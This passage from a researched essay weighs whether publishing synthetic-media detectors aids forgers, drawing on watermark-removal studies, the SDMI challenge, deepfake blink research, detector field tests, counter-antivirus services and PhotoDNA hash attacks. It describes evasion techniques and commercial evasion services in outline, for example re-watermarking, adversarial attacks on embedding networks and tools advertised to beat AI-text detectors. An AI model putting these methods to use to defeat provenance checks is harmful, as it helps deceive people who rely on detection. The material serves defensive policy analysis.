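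For some image watermarks, the encoder is more useful to an adversary than the detector. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) removed one watermark by embedding another on top of it, without using the detector, the keys or the model's gradients. They tested eight published schemes, not including SynthID. For three of them, embedding the same kind of watermark a second time reduced detection to nearly zero, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest earlier attacks in their comparison. For two others, no single added watermark reduced the detection rate below 50%.

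The new watermark also replaces the old one, so the adversary can claim the image as their own. They do not need to know which scheme the provider used, because Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified it from the image alone with 88% to 95% accuracy. A provider that keeps only one part private may therefore do better to withhold its encoder than its detector.

### The music industry's public oracle

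A much older public watermark checker was for audio. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies for controlling copies of digital music, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without it, the same song with it, and a second song with it. Contestants had to remove the watermark from the second song without spoiling the sound. They could submit attempts to an online "oracle", which reported only whether they had succeeded. SDMI published neither the software nor a description of how it worked.

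A team from Princeton, Rice and elsewhere defeated all four watermarks in about three weeks, and the oracle confirmed each success. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), Craver, McGregor and colleagues report working out most of the attacks by comparing the two versions of the first song. For one watermark, this revealed a pattern of faint echoes, and they then found what appeared to be the same method in a published patent. The oracle helped them rule out a wrong idea about this watermark by showing that correcting another distortion in the sound was not enough to remove it. Some debate remained over whether the attacks had damaged the music too much.

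The two technologies that were not watermarks show what samples and an oracle each contribute. One was a short authentication track meant to stop people compiling their own CDs. SDMI supplied 100 examples, but its oracle rejected even valid ones as "invalid". The team worked out much of how the track stored its data, but could not prove that its analysis was right. For the other, SDMI provided an oracle but no music samples. The team thought it could have mounted a statistical attack with hundreds or thousands of queries, but decided not to try.

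In *Position*, Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026) cite the SDMI challenge, whose watermarks Wu helped break, as a warning against public watermark detectors. They argue that public access to a detector is often enough for evasion, even when adversaries have no clean reference copy and no description of the method. The challenge only partly supports this. Contestants had no clean copy of the song they had to alter, but they did have clean and watermarked copies of another song, which gave them most of what they needed. The challenge is stronger evidence for the danger that the Google team sees in paired images.

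SDMI's planned system would have exposed much more than the challenge did. Every music player would have needed a watermark detector, so anyone who bought a player would have had one. Edward Felten, a member of the Princeton team, argued in InternetNews' *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI* that this would make a pirate's job much easier. He thought watermarks could work for some purposes, but not in a public scheme like that.

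### Signatures inside an image

Digital signatures let anyone check a mark without being able to forge it. The owner signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. Signed metadata already works this way, but it is easily lost. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) asked whether a signature could be part of the image itself and survive ordinary changes to it. Three of them also worked on SynthID-Image.

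They begin with a simple scheme that almost any change to the image breaks. The owner halves every pixel value, ignoring remainders, so 201 becomes 100 with a remainder of 1. The owner signs the resulting list of halves, then replaces the remainders with the bits of the signature. This changes no pixel value by more than one step, so the image looks the same. Anyone can separate the halves from the remainders and check that the signature matches the halves. But compressing the image changes the pixel values, and the signature no longer matches.

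To make the scheme more robust, Fairoze and colleagues replace the exact pixel values with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise the image's appearance. Resizing or compressing the image should change the embedding very little. The owner signs the embedding, then hides both the embedding and its signature in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A public detector extracts both, verifies the signature, calculates a new embedding from the image and checks that it is close to the signed one.

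A forger would provably have to either break the signature or find a different-looking image with nearly the same embedding. The proof assumes that finding such an image is hard, but it is easy for current embedding networks. The best version of one network, SSCD, had an AUC of 0.986 when distinguishing altered copies of an image from different images. After an attack that used the network's weights and changed pixel values by at most 4 steps out of 255, its AUC was 0.057. A forger could therefore take the signed embedding from a genuine watermarked image and make another picture match it. The best-performing network, DINOv2, was harder to fool, but an adversary could still break it efficiently.

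Limited space is also a problem, though Fairoze and colleagues expect it to be solvable. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, not counting the embedding, and the public image watermark they examined could reliably carry at most 200. The watermark could instead hold a reference to a database, but then nobody could check an image while the database was offline.

According to Milis and colleagues, some cryptographic watermarks for text need an unbroken stretch of the original text, which paraphrasing destroys, and others are impractical for predictable text.

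Even a working version of the image scheme would guarantee only that nobody could forge the mark. An adversary with full access could still try to remove it, and Fairoze and colleagues know of no watermark that would stop such an adversary from doing so without visibly damaging the image. A missing mark would therefore not show that an image was authentic.

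## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments so far, researchers acted as the adversary. How much a release matters in practice depends on whether real makers of fakes use detectors, and on how many of their fakes would evade detection anyway. Meituan trained LongCat-Image against a detector, but it used its own detector and aimed to produce realistic pictures. The best-known case of forgers apparently responding to detection research dates from 2018 and followed the publication of a clue for spotting fakes, not the release of a detector.

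### Deepfakes that blinked

A program called DeepFake, which became public in early 2018, let people replace one person's face with another's in a video. On 7 June that year, Li, Chang and Lyu posted a paper, *In Ictu Oculi*, reporting that the faces DeepFake made hardly ever blinked. The program learned a face from photographs, and people rarely post photographs of themselves with their eyes closed. The team estimated that even a snapshot taken at a random moment would catch a blink only 7.5% of the time.

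The team made 49 fake videos from clips of interviews and presentations, then used a neural network to count blinks. It found 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes. The network's AUC of 0.99 measures how well it told closed eyes from open ones, not how well it detected fakes. All the fakes came from the same program. A week later, The Register's *The eyes have it* (2018) explained to a wider audience that infrequent blinking could reveal a fake. A forger who read about this could respond without a detector, because anyone can see whether a face blinks.

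In *Detecting Fake Videos*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) quotes a press account that Lyu's team received anonymous emails a few weeks after posting the draft, with links to YouTube deepfakes whose subjects opened and closed their eyes more normally. Lyu wrote in The Conversation in 2019 that the latest deepfakes had adapted, though he did not say why. He had expected forgers to adapt, and the paper warned that they could add blinks by editing or by training on more data. In August 2018, TechSpot reported that he was holding back a better technique to keep "a little advantage over the forgers".

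The timing fits the idea that publication caused the change, and whoever emailed the team had presumably heard of its work. But the emails are a poor sample of deepfakes, because anyone who already had a video with normal blinking had a reason to send it after reading the paper. Without a count of blinking deepfakes from before June 2018, we can't tell whether they became more common.

Other generators could already produce faces that blink. *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018), which appeared nine days before Lyu's paper, described a system that copies head movements, gaze and blinks from a video of an actor to a video of someone else. The system learned each person's face from a few minutes of video, which would normally include some blinks. The same month, *End-to-End Speech-Driven Facial Animation with Temporal GANs* (Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic, 2018) presented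 a system that animates a single photograph to match a speech recording, with natural blinks. Better training data would therefore have produced blinking deepfakes before long. Publication may have sped this up for hobbyists using the DeepFake program, but we can't tell from the evidence by how much.

The same doubt applies to a later clue. Lyu, who went on to build a public detection platform, noticed that the two eyes in a GAN-made face often reflected different scenes. In an interview for Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*, he said that newer GANs had largely fixed this. He attributed the improvement to more training data, but added that people who build generators can learn from published papers.

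Both clues can be explained in a sentence, so a forger who reads about one knows what to fix. A neural network's weights contain no such explanation, so the blinking case is better evidence about the risk of publishing clues than about the risk of releasing detectors.

### Services that rewrite AI text

StealthGPT sells software that evades text detectors by rewriting AI text to look human. Alongside Gherman's *Is Pangram AI Detector Accurate?* (2026), an article on its website, the company advertises a tool that types text into a document with human-like keystrokes to "beat GPTZero and Turnitin effortlessly". It also claims that its rewriting removes invisible watermarks from text by Claude and Gemini.

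StealthGPT says that tests of its newest model exceeded its expectations for "bypass rates". A company can only measure a bypass rate by running text through a detector, so if the claim is true, a commercial evader does use detectors, at least for testing. The advertising does not establish whether the product works or whether the company trains its models on detector scores, as David and Gervais did in their experiments.

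Public detectors also help companies that sell tools for evading detection, because customers can check a rewritten essay before handing it in. But restricting access doesn't keep a detector from becoming a target. Turnitin sells its detector mainly to schools and universities, yet StealthGPT names Turnitin in its advertisement.

The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reports that both large technology companies and start-ups use social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that the tools now beat the detectors. Some sellers guarantee this, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists such guarantees among vendors' marketing claims, alongside the accuracy figures that detector makers advertise.

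*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, Originality and GPTZero, and an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. The tests included text altered by rewriting tools such as StealthGPT. Pangram's performance largely held up, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. Pangram was also the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text.

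Pangram is a commercial product that outsiders can use, so this result counts against the view that a detector inevitably fails once evaders can query it. But the rewriting tools may have been designed to evade other detectors, so the result does not show that Pangram withstood a determined attack. StealthGPT has also released a new model since the test.

A company that openly sells evasion also exposes its methods to detector makers, who can subscribe to its rewriting service, collect as much rewritten text as they like and train on it. The seller can then test against the retrained detector and adjust its software. This resembles the contest between spammers and filters that Dalvi and colleagues modelled, and test results from one month may not hold the next.

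### Why tested fakes are hard to find

For images, voices and video, a confirmed case of fraudsters or propagandists testing their fakes against a detector before using them would be much stronger evidence than the blinking case, where the emails show at most that some people knew about the research. Such testing would be hard to observe even if it were common.

Someone who has downloaded a detector can test fakes on their own computer without anyone else seeing. A query service keeps records, but a forger who uploads a fake looks much like a journalist who uploads the same file to check it. The public would learn of the forger's attempts only if the operator noticed one account submitting many versions of a file with steadily falling scores, and then disclosed it.

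The most successful fakes also attract no investigation. In the Forcepoint interview, Lyu described a survey in which almost every respondent had heard of deepfakes, but almost none said they had ever recognized one on their own. When investigators find a fake that passed a detector, they can rarely tell from the file alone whether its maker had tested it or was just lucky. They would need the maker's computer or messages, or the records of a testing service like those that criminals run for malware. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that testing is rare.

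Many people who make fakes have little reason to test them against detectors. Lyu recalled from his work as an expert witness that crude pornographic deepfakes drew viewers even when they were obviously fake. A detector doesn't help the victim if viewers don't care whether the video is real. A scammer who sends a cloned voice directly to someone's phone may never encounter a detector.

Experts report that more fakes are evading detection. In Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Hany Farid, Carlini's co-author, said that deepfakes had become so good that they evaded tools he had created. Lyu writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that synthetic faces, voices and bodies improved in 2025 far more than many experts had expected. Both attribute the change to better generators, which can defeat a detector even if their developers have never used it.

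### Failures that need no access

Ordinary photo editing with a chatbot can be enough to evade a detector. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used commercial chatbots to make deepfake faces look more natural. The edited images evaded leading detectors, and commercial face-recognition services still matched them to the same person. The requests resembled normal photo retouching and required no access to a detector. Commercial chatbots worked better than open-source models. The team was trying to evade detection, but someone who only wanted a better-looking picture could get much the same result.

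The largest field test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used media that people had found online and suspected of being fake. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service open to journalists and later the public, or from posts that X users had flagged. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

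Chandra and colleagues ran nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial models from seven companies on this material. They then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table shows AUCs, with averages in the first two columns of figures.

| Medium | Open detectors, original tests | Open detectors, field material | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
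|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper gives the average fall in AUC as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Its detailed results match the audio and image figures but show a 41% fall for video. With either video figure, the conclusion is that detectors that had been nearly perfect on academic tests did little better than guessing on this material.

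The commercial detectors did much better, but none reached 90% accuracy. The best scored 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio score is probably too high, because when the team could not trace a recording's source, it labelled the recording as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The collection is also harder than average, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves, and it leaves out any fake that nobody doubted.

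Some of the detectors' errors had ordinary causes. Background music reduced the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18% and raised the rate of missed fakes by about 26%. Chandra and colleagues note that people often add music to deepfakes, so someone who adds a soundtrack for effect may evade detection without meaning to. Before retraining, video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, probably because their developers had assumed that a video is either entirely real or entirely fake. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

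A newer generator can have the same effect. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors to tell human art from pictures made by two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 pictures in ten styles from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different design. The detectors had done well on the older generators but mistook many of the new pictures for human work, while still wrongly flagging few human artworks. Nobody had attacked the detectors, and the new generator's developers could not have used them because the team trained them for the study. Thakur and colleagues point out that a maker of fakes only has to switch to a newer public generator, while the detector and its threshold stay the same.

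### Open and commercial detectors on posted images

One test shows how much of a commercial detector's advantage may come from keeping up with new generators. For *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) collected images posted on X in the week after OpenAI launched its generator GPT-Image-2 on 21 April and compared them with photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The table shows how three open detectors and the commercial service Hive did on 200 images of each kind.

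| Detector | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, built on SigLIP2 | 84.5% | 19.0% | 82.8% |
| Open, built on SigLIP2 and DINOv2 | 79.5% | 11.0% | 84.2% |
| Open, Community Forensics | 9.5% | 0% | 54.8% |
| Hive | 84.0% | 0% | 92.0% |

Hive caught about as many AI images as the best open detector and raised no false alarms on the 200 photographs tested, although with such a small sample its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. But all three open detectors were trained before GPT-Image-2 existed. Hive named that generator as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 images it caught, so the company had apparently trained its detector on GPT-Image-2 images. The test therefore compares an up-to-date detector with three outdated ones.

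Community Forensics did so badly mainly because its threshold was too high for these images. Its scores still separated the AI images from the photographs, but around a much lower value. The photographs were at least 12 years older than the AI images and came from a different website, so the detectors may have responded to differences in cameras or compression as well as signs of AI.

Ali also checked the same 200 AI images for a SynthID watermark using OpenAI's public checker. It found a watermark in 36 of the 55 images posted on or after 25 April, but in none of the 145 posted earlier. OpenAI had apparently not yet begun watermarking when people made most of these images, so the checker missed them without anyone having removed a watermark.

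### Why open detectors do worse in the field

Open detectors did worse than the best commercial ones in both field tests, but their publication may not be the reason. Commercial developers can pay for recent training data and update their detectors often, while many open detectors come from academic projects that ended when the paper was published. Retraining brought the best open video and audio detectors close to the commercial ones, and Chandra and colleagues suggest that the commercial advantage may come mainly from the choice of training data.

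Retraining helped less with images, but *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) later described a detector that nearly closed that gap as well. It reached 81% accuracy on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images, against 82% for the best commercial detector. It used the same basic approach as an open detector that had scored only 63%, which is hardly better than calling every image fake. If adversaries' access to open detectors had caused the gap, a better-trained version of a published design should not have closed so much of it.

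Evasion also does not explain the open detectors' many false alarms. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, one open image detector caught 99.9% of the fakes before retraining, but only because it labeled nearly everything fake. An open audio detector also caught essentially every fake, but only 36% of its alarms were correct. In Ali's test, one open detector wrongly flagged 19% of unaltered photographs that were more than a decade old.

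Outsiders could also query the commercial detectors. Hive, for example, let Ali submit 100 images a day. The comparison is therefore between detectors with public weights and detectors open to limited queries, not between released and withheld detectors.

Releasing detectors may still have contributed to some failures. Another open image detector caught only 29% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024, and the data don't rule out that a few of the people who made them had tested against it. Measuring the effect of release would require running new fakes through two equally good and equally recent detectors, one released and one withheld, and none of these field studies had such a pair.

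## The record of malware scanners and image hashes

There is little evidence of forgers testing fakes against detectors, but police and courts have collected a good deal of evidence of criminals testing malware against antivirus software. Antivirus companies have to put their detectors on customers' computers, so criminals can install them too. Companies with systems that recognise known illegal images had more choice about what to release. Microsoft kept its method secret, Facebook published one, and Apple put one on its devices, and researchers later attacked all three.

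### A free scanner that shares what it receives

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can submit a file and see which antivirus products flag it. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the site uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists of web addresses, shows each one's verdict and lets users automate their submissions. This makes it a good way for malware authors to test whether a new program will be detected.

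But VirusTotal also shares the results with the companies whose products it runs, and they use the results to improve detection. It stores every file, as the news site heise reports in *Operation Endgame*, and may pass the file itself to paying customers. Suppose an author submits a new program and three of 70 scanners flag it. The author learns that the program would get past the other 67 that day, but the companies behind those 67 learn that three competitors flagged it, so they can examine the file and start blocking it. By testing there, the author gives up the secrecy that the program depends on.

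Honest users sometimes need secrecy too. A company may want to check a confidential document without showing it to outsiders, and a newsroom may want to do the same with leaked footage. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a separate service in which an organisation can see who has access to its analyses. Providers have to be careful about who gets such a service, because malware authors would also find it useful.

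### Paying for secrecy

Criminals soon set up scanning services that did not share files. The security company NetWitness (2010) described one, scan4u.biz, as a "criminal virustotal plus" that cost $25 a month or 15 cents a scan.

Scan4You, which opened in 2009, became the largest known service of this kind. Trend Micro, an antivirus company that tracked the service for years, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* that it charged $30 for 100,000 scans a month or 15 cents for a single scan. If a similar service for deepfake detectors charged the same bulk price, the 650,000 queries that Hussain and colleagues' score-based attack would need for a ten-second clip would cost about $200.

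According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one Scan4You customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, and built Scan4You into it so that criminals using the toolkit could test their malware without visiting the Scan4You site.

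A jury convicted one of the operators, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The court put the loss at $20.5 billion. That sum does not show how much harm the testing added, because some of the malware would have got past antivirus software anyway. The business was small. Trend Micro estimates it could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, the revenue from 500 monthly subscriptions.

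### What the queries gave away

Scan4You promised its users that it shared nothing with antivirus companies, and it switched off the function that reports file scans to Trend Micro. But it also let users check whether a web address had a bad reputation, and it sent those checks to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that the company had been collecting information from these checks since 2012. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, and in many cases Trend Micro blocked new addresses before the authors could use them. Trend Micro also passed some of its findings to the FBI.

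Trend Micro is describing its own success here and does not say how many campaigns it stopped. Still, queries to a hosted deepfake detector could yield the same kind of intelligence. A developer who publishes the weights loses that intelligence, because a serious adversary will stop using the hosted version.

Trend Micro had an easier task than the operator of a deepfake detector would have, because the checks it received came from a service built for criminals. A forger's queries to a deepfake detector would be mixed with queries from journalists.

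When Scan4You went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro expected its users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only large rival left. But address checks from VirusCheckMate hardly grew, and Trend Micro concludes that most of Scan4You's users stopped using public testing services. They may have managed without one, in which case Scan4You had added little to their success, or they may have begun testing privately with antivirus products they had installed themselves. Trend Micro suspects that some of the public services began as such private tools.

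Demand continued, and by 2025 another service, AVCheck, was among the largest in the world. On 27 May that year, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four web domains and their server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators had made undercover purchases and found email addresses linking the services to known ransomware groups. Related sites sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that antivirus programs miss it. A customer could therefore disguise a program, test it and try again.

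AVCheck's customers had paid for discretion, but the seized database contained their usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* reports that officers set up a fake login page to confront and warn users. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running the service, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

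These cases leave little doubt that adversaries will pay for access to detectors when evasion is profitable. They also show that a company gets little protection from restricting access to its own product, since these services offered many products at once. The court and police accounts do not show how much more often tested malware succeeded than untested malware.

### Three ways to handle an image hash

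A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits an image. A very simple one could shrink the image to an 8-by-8 grid and record whether each square is brighter than the average, which gives 64 bits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. A platform compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes of known images and flags close matches. The best-known use is finding copies of known child sexual abuse images. This differs from the task of a classifier, which judges images nobody has seen before.

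An adversary can evade a hash by altering an image until it no longer matches the entry on the list. They can also create a collision, in which two images that look different have the same hash. Someone could then send a harmless-looking picture that gets the recipient reported, which is the same kind of threat as a forged watermark.

Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and more than 150 organisations now use it. Microsoft restricts its use through licences and has never published the algorithm. But *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes how leaks gave outsiders code that computes the PhotoDNA hash of any image, without revealing the mathematics behind it. By contrast, Facebook released PDQ as open source in 2019, so anyone could study the whole method from the start.

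In 2021, Apple proposed using a neural network called NeuralHash to check photographs on users' devices as they uploaded them to iCloud. This required putting the network on the devices, and outsiders extracted it. Soon after its release, researchers showed that it was easy to make collisions, which are different images with the same hash. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash is still on its devices. Putting a detector on people's phones exposes it almost as fully as publishing its weights.

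### How the hashes held up

Studies disagree about how well perceptual hashes resist adversaries who can compute hashes but cannot use the details of the method. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably resistant to such adversaries, and acknowledges that many earlier studies had found otherwise. It attributes the resistance partly to random variation in the hashes. This test is too easy for PDQ and NeuralHash, because a real adversary can download PDQ and extract NeuralHash from a phone.

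In March 2026, PhotoDNA lost most of the protection that secrecy had given it. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images, in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. With this function, they could nearly always make an image evade PhotoDNA or make two different images match. The attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop, whereas earlier ones had taken hours on parallel machines and produced only near-matches. The researchers could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. The news site CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

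This description appeared nearly 17 years after PhotoDNA's introduction. Secrecy may well have delayed the strongest attacks, although an offender who worked out the function earlier would have had no reason to announce it. But secrecy did not make the design stronger. Once researchers had reconstructed the function, their attacks succeeded about as often as attacks on artifact detectors with published weights. These studies also do not show whether offenders evade PDQ more often than PhotoDNA in practice, and a comparison of open and restricted release would need that evidence.

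Secrecy also made it harder to check PhotoDNA's accuracy. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and looked for different images that matched and similar images that did not. Because Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, they tried two of the thresholds that earlier research had recommended.

| Hash | Different images that matched | Similar images missed |
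|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact matches only | 12 pairs | About two thirds |
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 1 pair | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 32 pairs | 18% |

The missed images are less worrying than they seem, partly because the "similar" ones include separate photographs taken in nearly the same pose, which a system for finding copies need not match. Apple also planned to count near-matches, which would have caught more copies but raised more false alarms. Neither hash produced a false match on the same number of pictures without people.

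The false matches cast doubt on the widely repeated claim that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is no more than one in 50 billion. The European Commission gave this figure in 2023, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he arrived at it. They found one false match at the stricter threshold among about 20.5 billion possible pairs, so the claim could be roughly right for a single comparison. But a platform compares each upload with a whole list of hashes. With a million hashes on the list, the rate they found would produce about one false match for every 20,000 photographs of faces.

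Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results and began looking for solutions, so outside scrutiny helped the hash's owner too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want developers to publish the designs of these hashes and how they test them, but share their own experimental scripts only with legitimate researchers after an ethical review. They also consider designing a hash that withstands an adversary with full access an unsolved problem, and a much harder one than designing a hash that withstands an adversary who can only query it.

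Replacing a broken hash is difficult. Young and colleagues suggest changing the hash function as one response to reverse engineering, but warn that an organisation may be unable to move its existing database to the new function. An organisation that received only hashes has no images from which to compute new ones. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen existing hashes against evasion without retraining them. However, the method alters the images, and for some hashes the changes are visible. Weaker settings preserve the images better but give less protection.

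### Where the comparison breaks down

Makers of fakes probably have more ways to evade a detector than malware authors do. Malware has to keep working after its author disguises it, which limits the changes the author can make, while a synthetic image only has to look right, so its maker can change the lighting, crop the picture or generate a different face. Fakes may also need to evade detection only briefly. Scanners that all miss a piece of malware today can catch it next week after an update, but by then a fake recording released the night before an election may already have influenced the vote.

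Submissions are also less useful to the operator of a deepfake detector than to an antivirus company, which can block a malicious file it receives on every computer it protects. The detector's operator could store a hash of a suspicious upload and recognise copies later, even if the detector had passed it. But the next picture from the same generator would not match that hash, and the operator would have to retrain the detector to have a chance of catching it. Police can't always intervene either, because many uses of synthetic media are legal. StealthGPT openly advertises help with evading detection, a service that Scan4You's successors had to sell to criminals.

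Unlike artifact detectors, image hashes are used to find copies of images already on a list. Someone evading a hash has to keep the original picture recognisable, a constraint that the maker of a new synthetic image doesn't face. A reviewer with legal access to the listed image can also settle a false alarm by comparing it with the flagged one. When an artifact detector flags a photograph, there is usually no original to compare it with.

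## What developers and lawmakers have decided

Developers of synthetic media detectors have had more choice about release than antivirus companies, which had to give customers the detector in order to sell it. Some detectors are free to download, while others can be queried only by approved organisations. By 2020, the top three teams in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had released their methods. Lyu built a detection platform for the public. TrueMedia.org gave journalists access first and everyone else later.

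Companies that run popular generators can see data that outside researchers can't, such as how often someone submits altered copies of the same file to a checker, so their decisions about release may reflect private knowledge of the risk. But those decisions may also reflect the need to keep customers and, since August 2026, to comply with laws in California and the European Union.

### Public checkers for images and audio

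OpenAI has varied how much access it gives to its detectors. It published the weights of an early text detector, which researchers later used to train generators. It shelved another text detector in 2023 "due to its low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In 2024, it offered an image classifier as a research preview.

In May 2026, OpenAI opened a web page where anyone can upload an image and learn whether it came from OpenAI's tools (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The checker searches for signed metadata and for a SynthID watermark, which OpenAI adopted through a partnership with Google. It does not judge how the image looks. On 31 July, OpenAI extended the checker to audio and added an API, which lets other companies' software submit files automatically.

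The checker reports whether it found a signal, but not who made the file. If it finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because editing may have removed the metadata or damaged the watermark. An adversary therefore gets little more than the verdict. According to an OpenAI help page, the API also has usage limits, which organisations can apply to raise. These limits hinder a forger who submits hundreds of pictures hoping for a false alarm more than they hinder someone removing a watermark.

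In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website that checks images, audio, video and text for Google's watermark. Google gave early testers access first, and journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. The site highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark, which gives an adversary more information than a verdict alone because it suggests where to alter the file.

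Six months later, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that Google was letting everyone check images in the app. A user uploads a picture and asks whether Google's AI made it. Gemini looks for the watermark and adds its own reasoning. According to an overview by the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, the public can now check videos this way too, while the more detailed website remains limited to early testers and journalists who verify media. Google therefore now has graded access, although neither announcement explains why it began with a small group.

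The EBU adds that internet users have since made tools that claim to remove SynthID watermarks. The public checker may have helped their makers test them, but the checker was not necessary, since most of the methods in the *MARKNULL* experiments worked without any queries. The EBU got a Google image past the detector by photographing it on a screen.

Because OpenAI and Google now use the same kind of watermark for images, an adversary might also use one company's checker to practise attacks on the other's. Google's engineers warned that a published decoder could be used this way, but a checker that returns only a verdict is much less useful for such practice.

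Meta and TikTok opened checkers in the summer of 2026, and Nvidia introduced a detector for video. The table shows who can use the main tools, including two for text.

| Tool | What it looks for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, in the Gemini app | SynthID watermark, signed metadata | Anyone |
| Google, SynthID Detector website | SynthID watermark | Early testers, journalists who verify media |
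| OpenAI, images and audio | SynthID watermark, signed metadata | Anyone |
| Meta | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Anyone |
| TikTok | Watermarks and signed metadata from ByteDance tools | Anyone |
| Nvidia, Synthetic Video Detector | Accidental traces in AI-made video | Broadcasters, news agencies and moderators, plus a public demo |
| OpenAI, text | OpenAI's text watermark | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
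| Anthropic, text | Anthropic's text watermark | Eligible organisations and selected companies |

The five tools for Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok images recognise only media from the companies whose signals they read. They can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. The EBU cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the watermark.

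The only artifact detector in the table is Nvidia's, which is meant to catch videos from many generators. Nvidia offers it to professionals, but the public demo weakens that restriction. The company says the detector gives a score for each frame and a probability for the whole video. If the demo shows those numbers, anyone can get the detector's scores, although attacks that rely on scores take many queries and the EBU found the demo slow.

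### Why text checkers are not public

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024, after a *Wall Street Journal* report, the company confirmed that it had built a detector for the watermark but had not released it. The Decoder (2024) reported that the detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on text that had been translated, rewritten by another AI model, or altered by inserting special characters between words and then removing them. OpenAI concluded that evading it was "trivial". The company also worried that a detector might unfairly single out people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

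None of those methods requires the detector, so OpenAI's account doesn't support the detection dilemma. If people can already remove the watermark that easily, access to the detector can't help them much.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Van der Watt reported in *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in an internal survey said a text detector would put them off. But in a worldwide survey OpenAI commissioned, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one.

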